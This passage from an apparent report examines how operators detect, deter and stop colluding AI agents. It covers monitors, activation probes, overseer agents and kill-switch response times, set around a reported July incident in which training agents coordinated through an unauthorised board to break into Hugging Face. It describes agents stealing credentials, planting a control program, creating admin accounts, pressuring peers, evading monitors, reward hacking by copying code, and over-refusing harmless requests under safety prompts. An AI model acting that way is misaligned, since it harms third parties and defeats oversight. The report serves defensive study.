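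If so, monitoring should still work fairly well against a long intrusion, which requires a lot of planning. It may work less well at the beginning, when a group is easiest to stop, because leaving a short note for another agent takes little reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how long the reasoning of new models will remain useful for monitoring. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably fail to do the job developers now expect of it. OpenAI says preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research.

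Competition between developers could make this goal harder to reach. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model process information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until a model's reasoning was completely hidden from people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

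If developers reward a model during training for triggering fewer alarms, it may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of the rewards.

### Finding ten messages in a million

Even an accurate monitor can overwhelm the people who have to act on its alarms. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose agents send 1,000,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

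- true alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false positives: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, although the monitor classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 168 hours, or four working weeks, to investigate them all.

People also get worse at reviewing as alarms accumulate. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who start approving requests by reflex or trust the software too readily. They recommend limiting each reviewer's load and occasionally inserting known bad examples to test whether the reviewer still catches them.

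A second automatic check can reduce the number of alarms a person has to investigate. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, which would take a person three hours. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same model.

The proportion of false alarms also depends on which channel the operator monitors. On a channel where one message in ten is harmful, the same monitor would produce 90,000 true alarms and only 900 false ones per million messages. An unauthorised message board could easily be such a channel, so an alarm there deserves a much quicker response than one from the ordinary gateway.

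The operator may not need to catch every message to stop a group. If all ten harmful messages came from the same few agents, one true alarm could lead an investigator to the others. The nine true alarms would also cluster around those agents, while false alarms would be more scattered, unless some innocent task triggered the monitor repeatedly.

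## Can software recognise a coordinated group of agents?

Software can look for clusters of suspicious behaviour even when no single message would trigger an alarm. For example, one agent might list the files on a server, another test a password, and a third copy a folder. Each action may be routine, but together they look like an intrusion, especially if each agent had just read a note from the previous one.

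An attacker can exploit a monitor that overlooks such connections. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers split an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

### How weak clues add up

Suppose one in 10,000 groups of agents is coordinating without permission, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Software notices that the agents in one group all opened the same obscure folder within a minute, which is three times as likely if they are coordinating. The odds rise to 3 to 9,999, and the probability is

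3 / (3 + 9,999) ≈ 0.03%.

Five independent clues of this strength multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability to about 2.4%. Nine would raise it to 66%. Software can therefore combine clues that are each too weak to justify action into strong evidence.

The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more likely except through coordination. Clues from agents that run on the same model often aren't independent. If all five agents open the folder because the model tends to open it, five visits are no more informative than one, and the probability stays at 0.03%. If the clues overlap only partly, so that each one after the first multiplies the odds by 1.2, the probability is 0.06%. Software that treated these clues as independent would report 2.4%, nearly 40 times the correct figure.

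The large number of possible groups also leads to false positives. Twenty agents can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more. If each group had a one in 10,000 chance of looking coordinated by accident, software that checked them all would expect about 105 false positives. It therefore needs an alarm threshold set for the whole search, not for each group separately. The search can be quick if every agent has a suspicion score. The most suspicious group of any size then consists of the highest-scoring agents, so the software has to check only one group of each size.

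### Following the order of contacts

*SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes software that builds a graph of agents while they work, with each agent shown as a point and contacts between agents as lines. An AI model then assesses whether the behaviour of the agents and their tools breaks the operator's security policies, and people review its findings to reduce false alerts.

In July, a graph of the agents' interactions, with the time of each, could have linked the agent that posted the 14 Hugging Face credentials to any agent that read the post and then contacted Hugging Face. A count of messages would not show the order of these events, which matters because an agent that contacted Hugging Face before reading the post must have had another reason.

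Software can find suspicious patterns that the operator hasn't described in advance. In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou and Wang (2025) train software to compress and then reconstruct a series of graphs of agents and their contacts. The software flags the agents and contacts it reconstructs badly, since these are unlike the rest. Zhou and Wang designed the method to catch false claims and errors spreading through a group. Stolen credentials might spread along similar routes, but attacking agents have a reason to hide their contacts, unlike agents passing on an honest mistake.

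Unusual activity can also have an innocent cause. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists sudden bursts of activity and odd patterns of agents joining and leaving among the signs that appear only over a sequence of messages. A company that starts 500 agents to meet a deadline would produce both.

Graphs also depend on good records. With OpenAI's shared credential, all users of the package store might have appeared as a single point. If agents communicate through a channel that nobody logs, the graph will have no line between them.

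### Comparing agents with an uncoordinated baseline

Shared training can make agents act alike without any contact. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, say the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents is distinguishing coordination from correlation. Regulators who look for cartels face the same problem, because competitors may all raise their prices when their costs rise, without colluding.

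Unlike these regulators, AI operators can run the same agents again without contact between them. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors replay episodes with some or all of the communication removed, to see whether the coordination persists. In Anthropic's game-building trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their first code branch. That result would be expected if isolated copies chose the name 60% of the time, but if they chose it 1% of the time, something must have connected the agents.

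The connection might still have an innocent cause, such as a server failure that made all the agents retry at once, so the baseline has to reproduce their conditions as well as their task. The agents in the baseline also must not be coordinating. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, a baseline that removed the private channel but left the public listings would have made coordinated prices look normal, because the agents could still coordinate through the listings.

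Baselines work well for tests that operators run repeatedly, such as ExploitGym. They are harder to build for new kinds of work because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, nobody may know what uncoordinated behaviour looks like there.

### Reading the models' activations

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. They record the activations of colluding and honest agents, then calculate the direction d that best separates the two. For a new agent with activations z,

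score = z · d,

and a high score means the agent's activations resemble those of the colluders.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, released in April and since revised. In their training scenarios, a committee of four agents chose between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to promote the worse option. In one scenario, the committee had to decide which patient would receive a liver transplant, and the colluders favoured the patient whom a hospital's largest financial donor wanted treated.

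The study compared five ways of scoring a group. The first takes the highest score of any agent. The second subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0, the first method gives 2.0 and the second gives 1.8. If all four agents score 2.0, perhaps because the subject is sensitive, the first still gives 2.0 but the second gives zero. The second method avoids that false positive, but would miss a group in which every agent colludes.

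Rose and colleagues argue that no known method is best in every case. The most revealing measure is an agent's highest score over time if it colludes rarely but leaves strong signs, and its average score if it colludes constantly but leaves faint ones.

They trained the probes on the committees and tested them on seven unfamiliar tasks. Six were workplace tasks, including code review, stock recommendations and a software release. In the seventh, a blackjack game, one agent hid a count of the cards in its table talk so that its partner knew when to bet more. The table shows each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

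| Model | Committees | Unfamiliar workplace tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 (three tasks only) | 0.99 |

These figures somewhat overstate the performance an operator could expect. Each is the best result from the five methods, and the best method varied between models and tasks, so an operator would not know in advance which to choose. The blackjack result is still impressive, because Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs by reading transcripts, even when given examples.

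The results are much weaker when the false positive rate is low enough for an operator to use. On the workplace tasks, the best method caught 38% of collusion runs when Rose and colleagues allowed false positives in 1% of honest runs. If one run in 10,000 were collusive, a flagged run would have only about a 0.4% chance of involving collusion. The 1% rate is also uncertain, because there were only 36 honest runs, and a single false positive would have made the rate almost 3%.

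Larger groups may be even harder to recognise. When two of eight Qwen3-32B agents colluded, the best AUROC on the workplace tasks was 0.64. The July message board had about 1,200 users, far more than the eight agents in that test.

Probes also require access to every agent's activations. A provider running its own models has this access, as does an operator running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), but a customer who rents a model does not.

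### Did the probes detect a decision or an instruction?

In Rose and colleagues' training data, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this in November.

Their committees had three to eight agents, most of them running on Qwen3-14B. They repeated the main comparison with Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on a second task in which agents reviewed code with a hidden flaw. The monitor received each agent's public messages and activations but not its instructions or private messages. Some agents in the honest comparison groups received the colluders' instructions but refused them, and others used a private channel for legitimate coordination.

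The study identified three pitfalls in earlier evaluations. One was scoring a group after its vote, when the outcome reveals whether its members colluded. A rule that only checked whether agents voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. A defender needs to detect collusion before the group acts, so a fair test scores every attempt before the vote, including those that fail.

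Another problem, which Mohsin and Rahman had suspected, was that a probe could respond to more than an agent's decision to collude. When they trained a probe by Rose and colleagues' method, it could not tell colluders from agents that had refused, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe trained with the refusers as honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the model's input. Removing them also made the input unlike anything in the probe's training, which may explain part of the fall. But the same probe flagged 59% of the colluders that had received instructions and never acted on them, so it was clearly detecting more than a decision.

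Comparisons with monitors that read text can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's option in public before the vote. The best monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build to read the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts, compared with 86% for their strongest probe. Most of that gap exists because the public messages lacked the evidence, not because the text monitors read them badly.

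The next table shows the share of 1,000 committee attempts that each detector caught before the vote, with 1% of honest runs falsely flagged.

| Detector | Attempts caught | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' method, trained on the new data | 6% | Confuses refusers with colluders |
| Best AI model reading public messages | 25% | Most attempts leave little public evidence |
| Probe trained with refusers and honest coordinators | 86% | Mostly detects the instruction |
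| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% | Confuses honest private coordination with collusion |

To train the last probe, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each one decide whether to join. The probe therefore had to distinguish joiners from refusers by something other than their instructions. Its AUROC was still 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions, which suggests that activations contain some trace of the decision. More examples did not improve the probe.

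### Why honest private coordination has to be in the test

If only the colluders in a test have a private channel, a detector can score well by flagging private conversation. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector and found that it flagged 88% of colluders but also 76% of honest coordinators. It flagged only 19% of ordinary agents, so a test that compared colluders only with ordinary agents would have made it look far better than it was.

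Even simpler shortcuts can separate colluders from ordinary agents. A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, the number of messages and the size of the committee did so with an AUROC of 0.88. When it had to separate colluders from agents that had refused the instructions, its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance.

A detector that equates private agreement with collusion would constantly flag agents that a company intends to work together. Coding agents may privately agree on who will repair which file, and a security team's agents may discuss weaknesses all day. Even the probe trained on agents' choices produced its worst false positives on honest coordinators.

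### Collusion without an instruction

A probe that detects instructions is still useful when an attacker has planted an instruction that the monitor cannot read. But OpenAI's agents began cooperating without any instruction to do so.

Mohsin and Rahman ran a test closer to that case. They trained some agents' models to collude and gave every agent on the committee the same honest instructions. A probe separated the altered agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original alarm threshold it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs as well as every colluding one. The probe trained on choices raised no false positives but caught only 14% of the colluding runs. The test covered 10 scenarios, and the probes may have responded to traces of the training text.

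Thresholds shifted less between the committee and code-review tasks. Probes from one task ranked agents almost perfectly on the other, but the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate gave 2.5% when transferred in one direction and 4.0% in the other. An operator can correct this by resetting the threshold using honest activity from the new task, provided it is sure the activity is honest.

Probes have done worst on collusion that arose without being requested or trained. Both studies used a setting from Shi and colleagues (2026) in which agents approve one another's work without being able to check it properly. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because the agents colluded openly. In Rose and colleagues' version, the best of five methods reached 0.73 and three were close to 0.50.

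Rose and colleagues found explicit talk of collusion in only 2 of their 229 collusive rounds. They generated new runs, while Mohsin and Rahman used those published by Shi and colleagues, which may explain why their results differ. Rose and colleagues also caution that some of their agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded. For now, an operator worried about spontaneous collusion has little reason to prefer probes to reading the messages, and could reasonably use both.

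### Overseers modelled on human regulators

A person or program still has to decide what to do with these clues. Idowu and colleagues propose overseer agents, which would do for AI agents what market regulators do for companies. An overseer would watch messages, tool calls and changes to shared memory for unusual coordination. It would look more closely if it had a weak suspicion, and could restrict communication or alert a person if the suspicion were stronger.

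The proposal borrows several safeguards from human institutions. An overseer should gain nothing from the other agents' success, just as independent observers of construction bids have no stake in who wins. The team that trains agents to perform well should not set the threshold for detecting collusion. Some audits should be random, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Operators should replace overseers from time to time, because human regulators who deal with the same companies for years can come to think like them.

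Cartel investigators also offer immunity to the first member that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by exposing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding the first agent that reports its partners, but they warn that agents might file false reports or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. The threat of a future penalty may also be weak, because it would probably not have deterred the July agents that volunteered to ruin their own tasks.

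These are still proposals. The evidence that they work comes mostly from human markets and from simulations of agents setting prices, both of which are very different from computer intrusions.

### When the overseer shares the agents' weaknesses

If an overseer runs on the same model as the agents, an argument that persuades them to join an attack may also persuade the overseer that the attack is acceptable. In a milder version of this problem, METR's AI analysts tended to adopt the attacking agents' viewpoint.

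Adding more overseers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two overseers each miss 10% of coordinated groups and their weaknesses are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but if their weaknesses are identical, they still miss 10%. Treating similar overseers as independent is the same error as counting five visits to a folder as five independent clues.

Idowu and colleagues recommend that agents use models with different designs, training and developers, so that they are less likely to settle on the same strategy. Overseers would benefit from the same variety, though models from different developers may still learn from similar text and share some blind spots. An outside model would normally lack access to the agents' activations, so an operator may have to choose between an independent overseer and the extra evidence from probes.

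An operator could sensibly combine an overseer from another developer, fixed rules that no argument can influence, and people who check a sample of the overseer's decisions. The operator could measure how much the weaknesses of these three overlap by staging coordinated groups of agents and counting how many get past all of them.

### From committee votes to cyberattacks

None of these group detectors appears to have published results on a real cyber operation. The agents in both probe studies exchanged messages and made decisions in simulated settings. Some of the scenarios involved security flaws, but no agent broke into a computer. In an actual intrusion, an agent may work for days and read large amounts of output from its tools, which could make its activations unlike those the probe was trained on.

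OpenAI has the records to run a better test. It could check whether a detector can distinguish agents that used the July board from agents that took the same hacking test without it. To avoid the problems above, this comparison should use only records from before the break-in and include agents that collaborated legitimately through OpenAI's approved tool.

Even a good result on old records wouldn't show how agents behave when they know about the detector. When Mohsin and Rahman told their agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but agents trained to evade the monitor, rather than just told to, might be much better at it.

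## Can agents be trained or instructed not to join in?

Isolation and monitoring have to work even against an agent that tries to get around them. A developer can also use training or instructions to try to make agents less inclined to do so. Training changes the model, so the effect remains wherever the model is used. Instructions are usually in the system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the agent's task and can rewrite in minutes.

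According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to attack each ExploitGym program only through the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. They discussed this rule extensively and put enormous effort into getting around it.

### How rewards can teach cooperation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and software scores the results. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the software checks only the answer, an answer reached by cheating can score as well as one reached honestly. In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test environment, copied the original and scored well, so training reinforced the copying.

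Agents can learn to cooperate in the same way. OpenAI reports that some agents first wrote notes in shared systems as memory for themselves, or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that other agents were using the system and that they could collaborate through it. If a note helped one of them reach the right answer, training reinforced the steps that led to it, including reading the note. The writer and the reader run on the same model, so both are more likely to look for notes in later attempts.

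A simplified example shows how such a habit grows. Suppose agents solve a task in 20% of attempts when they work alone and 50% when they look for notes. If they look for notes in a share q of attempts, a basic form of reinforcement learning strengthens the habit at a rate proportional to

q(1 − q) × (0.5 − 0.2).

This is about 0.003 when agents look for notes in 1% of attempts and 0.075, or 25 times faster, when they look in half of attempts. A developer could therefore see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid increase, without ever rewarding cooperation itself.

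OpenAI found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication increased while the overall rate barely changed. One possible reason is that only some messages improve a score. For example, a shared answer may raise it a lot, while a test file does not raise it at all. The serious cases were probably still a small part of the total, because OpenAI plotted them on an enlarged scale. OpenAI also reviewed a single run retrospectively and did not make a controlled comparison, so reward is a plausible but unproven cause of the increase.

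OpenAI can't simply penalise every shortcut, because users often want agents to find an unexpected, more efficient method. It also can't penalise all cooperation without undermining the approved tool its agents use to share work.

### Why agents joined an attack they knew was out of scope

Most of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face for information. Of the 100 agents that METR's AI analysts examined, about 60 seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 showed signs of joining because another agent had assigned them work or the group had divided it up. These judgements are rough, and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

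The agents' reasoning shows how they justified going ahead. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had obtained credentials for a cloud service. In METR's paraphrase, it noted that nothing on the board forbade using them outside Hugging Face and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. It treated the lack of a prohibition from the other agents as permission, which only its operator could give.

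One agent refused to take part, though it had much the same information as the many that did not refuse. It inferred that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account containing malicious datasets. It's unclear why this agent refused.

Some agents joined in but refused to take particular actions. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another agent found credentials for an email account and asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first obeyed. The second agent appears to be the one that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and devised the first hostile dataset, so it seems to have had a firmer rule against deceiving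 people than against breaking into their computers.

Refusals like these did little to stop the group, partly because no agent told a human about the attack. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting someone. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised concerns on the message board instead. An operator could give every agent a simple way to contact a person and an instruction to use it. This might not have changed most agents' behaviour, but a report from an agent that refused could have exposed the whole group.

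### Training agents to distrust unofficial messages

OpenAI plans to expand its training so that agents can resist manipulation through "non-verified channels". Presumably its approved collaboration tool is a verified channel and a note in a package store is not. OpenAI has not described how it will train this resistance. One way would be to plant notes in the training environment and give agents a high score only if they carried on with their own tasks. Agents would then learn to treat a request for a missing file as text rather than as an instruction.

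An agent would also have to learn to keep refusing when another agent presses it. METR describes an agent that had promised to ruin its own task for an experiment, then tried to put off doing so by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would help hundreds of others. The first agent eventually reasoned that it should go ahead, though METR isn't certain that it did. Training on single requests might not prepare an agent for this kind of pressure.

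A bigger limitation is that teaching agents to ignore orders might not address the most common reasons they joined. METR's findings suggest that only about a quarter of the agents joined because of assigned or divided work. For example, an agent could refuse every request on the board and still use the credentials it found there.

Other parts of OpenAI's plan address this more directly. OpenAI intends to teach models about the harm of unauthorised access early in training, and to add reward models (AI models that score behaviour) to discourage unsafe actions later. It will also set thresholds at which staff must contain a problem immediately, correct it during the training run, or fix it before the next one. Such a threshold might have caught the rise in serious communication if OpenAI had been measuring it at the time. Agents could also learn to hide misbehaviour from the reward models,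 just as they could from a monitor.

OpenAI published these plans in August. The agent that used DNS to reach an outside chatbot did so during training in September, but it is unclear how much of the new training its model had received by then.

### What the production prompt and harness changed

OpenAI's preliminary results for instructions are more encouraging. The July agents had a short, generic system prompt, while Codex has one that encourages the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the attack, OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. With a production harness and prompt, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. For example, if half the agents compromised such systems at baseline, fewer than one in 200 would do so with the production setup.

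OpenAI doesn't give the rates, and it calls the harness Codex's in one part of its report and ChatGPT's in another. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the improvement could have come from the wording of the instructions, different tools, or both. The result doesn't measure the effect of better training, because the comparison concerned the software and instructions around the model.

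OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, so it is also unclear which models would benefit as much. By July 25 the company had stopped running the unusually persistent research model behind most of the attack, so the result may come from a model that was easier to restrain.

OpenAI also does not report whether the agents in this test could find an active message board. A prompt that restrains an agent working alone might have less effect after several days of messages from hundreds of other agents. The test also counts compromised systems, so it might miss the start of a group, since an agent could post to the July board without compromising anything.

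OpenAI could answer most of these questions by testing a model before and after the new training, with each prompt, and with and without a simulated board of persuasive agents. Each of the eight combinations would be run with the same harness. The runs would need to be long, because agents were more likely to use the July board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

### A price in useful cooperation

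Instructions that make agents suspicious can also make them worse at working together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Seven agents worked to improve the production of a porous crystal, with one managing the project and another controlling the laboratory's robot. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. The attack succeeded if any agent ordered the robot to make a mixture that would blow up the laboratory.

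The instruction could travel through several agents before it reached the robot. The agents rewrote it on the way, so a filter looking for the original wording could have missed later versions.

The researchers tried two types of defence, each in a passive and an active form. The first was a general safety instruction in the system prompt. The second was a planted memory, a false record at the start of an agent's history in which it had received a malicious request and handled it safely. The memories described unrelated situations, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an address. Both defences only added text to the model's input and did not retrain it.

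The researchers measured cooperation by giving agents unusual but harmless requests and counting how many they accepted. The table shows averages across five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and to counteract their spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
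| Planted memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Planted memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Both instructions roughly halved the number of explosions, but agents rejected between 39% and 48% of the harmless requests. On average, the planted memories did not make agents reject more harmless requests. A specific example may help a model recognise a malicious request, while a general warning makes it wary of anything odd. The active memory had the best safety score, but its lead over the instructions is within the margin of error.

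Results differed widely between models. With either instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 26.1% or 16.7% of the harmless requests, depending on the instruction, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe with either instruction, as the share of its simulations without an explosion fell from 86.1% to 72.2% or 66.7%. Operators therefore have to retest a prompt whenever they change the model.

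These early results come from models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the trade-off may be quite different for current agents. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple attacks and defences. Accepting odd requests is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because the researchers didn't check whether the laboratory's work suffered. Still, an operator that measured only safety would have chosen the instructions given to GPT-4o without noticing that they made it less cooperative.

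### Resistance in Microsoft's network

Malicious instructions have also spread among agents using newer models. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with over 100 agents, running on models from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. Each agent represented a person and could post in a forum, send private messages, and trade. Many had already interacted with one another for weeks.

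In one test, the researchers sent an agent a message, posing as a game, that asked for its owner's private data and told the agent to pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group complied. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. Each agent had forwarded it to one other, so c × p in the earlier formula for worms was about 1, which was enough to keep the message circulating but not to make it spread faster.

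Agents could also be misled by apparent agreement. An attacker used three false identities to contact agents about a fake audit, and each identity vouched for the other two. Many agents checked the story with these supposed colleagues and then disclosed private information. Some refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential." The July agents faced real peers, but they also tended to treat other agents' participation as a reason to join.

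A few of Microsoft's agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to police the network. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, though its prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

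This resembles the planted memories, because the agents had read an example of caution before they encountered an attack. But Microsoft Research did not measure how much the resistance reduced successful attacks, and only a few agents started it. A false accusation against an innocent agent also spread on the same forum. The accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence, and an agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. Operators would do better to give every agent a tested example of refusal than to rely on a cautionary post becoming popular.

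Microsoft Research recommends training models to treat all messages from other agents as untrusted and to doubt claims that many agents repeat. This goes further than OpenAI's plan for unverified channels because it would also cover malicious requests sent through approved channels. However, it could worsen the drawback that Peigné and colleagues found, because agents that distrust all other agents may reject useful work.

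### Fewer attempts, but no boundary

An agent can't use a network connection that doesn't exist, however many times it tries. Training and instructions only make an attempt less likely, and even a small chance per agent matters when an operator runs thousands of them. The perfect safety scores in the chemistry simulation came from only 36 runs each. With a true failure rate of 8%, all 36 runs would still be safe about one time in 20.

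Suppose that 10% of agents would try to break into a forbidden system, and that better training and instructions cut this to 0.1%, a hundredfold reduction like the one OpenAI reported. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of n agents tries is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The formula gives a 2% chance of an attempt with 20 agents and 70% with 1,200. With 10,000, an attempt is almost certain. The formula understates the risk when agents can communicate, because the first to succeed can leave instructions for the rest, and most of the July board's established users joined the attack once it began.

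The reduction would still be very valuable because monitors would have far fewer agents to catch. Among 1,200 agents, the expected number that try would fall from 120 to about one. If isolation also worked, that agent could not recruit others. But copies of a model share the same training gaps, so an unusual task or a persuasive message could affect hundreds of them at once. Operators therefore need network limits and permissions that work even if the training fails completely.

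## How quickly can a group of agents be stopped?

If agents get past those limits as well, the operator has to stop them. The time this takes has four parts:

response time = detection + decision + delivery + removal.

Stopping a group of agents has four parts. Detection ends when an alarm reaches a person or program that can act on it, and decision ends when one of them orders a stop. Delivery ends when the order takes effect on the agents. Removal ends when nothing the agents left behind, such as a running program or a stolen password, still gives access to anything. A company that times only delivery can truthfully advertise a shutdown that takes seconds, even if the other parts take days.

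### Where the time went in July

OpenAI's detection worked on June 27, but its staff decided to let the run continue. OpenAI did not contain the agents until July 20, over three weeks later. A faster off switch would not have shortened this delay, because the staff had chosen not to stop the run.

During the attack on Hugging Face, the delay was in detection. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI received the alert that started its response, eight days and seven hours after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems. By then Hugging Face had shut the agents out without OpenAI's help.

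Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 that day, five and a half hours after the alert. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were using stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 secrets, some of which belonged to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of a machine underneath the package store, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. A pause half an hour after the alert would probably have prevented all of this. The timeline doesn't separate the time spent investigating the alert from the time spent working out how to stop the runs.

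### What continues after a model stops

Stopping a model prevents its agents from choosing new steps, but programs they have already started can keep running. On July 11 an agent put a small control program on Hugging Face's servers. The program checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and ran any it found. If OpenAI had stopped all its models that evening, the program would have kept checking, on machines that OpenAI did not control. A later agent that could write to the dataset might have used the program to run new commands.

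Stopping a model doesn't cancel the credentials it has copied. Usually only the organisation that issued a credential can cancel it, so OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials during its own investigation.

A stolen signing key is even harder to deal with, because whoever holds it can make new credentials that the system will accept. Cancelling existing credentials achieves little until the operator replaces the key. The material that let agents regain administrator access on July 19 included such a key, and it worked whether or not the agents that left it were still running.

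In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas in the package store that agents had used for messages. They also shut down six pods (groups of containers) that agents had started. They then reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, with its database and storage. Agents had also set up public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal network to the internet, and these would have stayed open even if every model had been switched off.

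Deleting everything at once would have been a mistake, because the agents' files contained the Hugging Face credentials that linked the agents to the attack. The agents had stored these files in an account on another company's service, and OpenAI preserved them before removing them from public view.

An operator can't shut down a model it hasn't identified, and OpenAI took time to identify the models involved. By July 23, it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind the attack. It later identified another version, which had little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

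### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now expects its security, safety and research teams to pause an activity if its monitoring system pages them and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said in August that it was also working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

The advantage of this rule is that the run pauses when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. On June 27 staff needed a reason to stop the run, but under the rule they would have needed evidence that the alert was false to keep it going. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alert can still let the agents continue.

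The 30 minutes also exclude the time before staff are paged. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If both steps took the full time, agents could continue for an hour, plus any time before the monitors detected them. Even 30 minutes for the decision alone could have been too long to keep Hugging Face's stolen credentials off the July message board.

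An incident in September, about a month after OpenAI published its rule, showed that a quick alarm is not enough. A monitor detected the agent that had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left people unsure whether it should have stopped.

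### How Control Room stops a job

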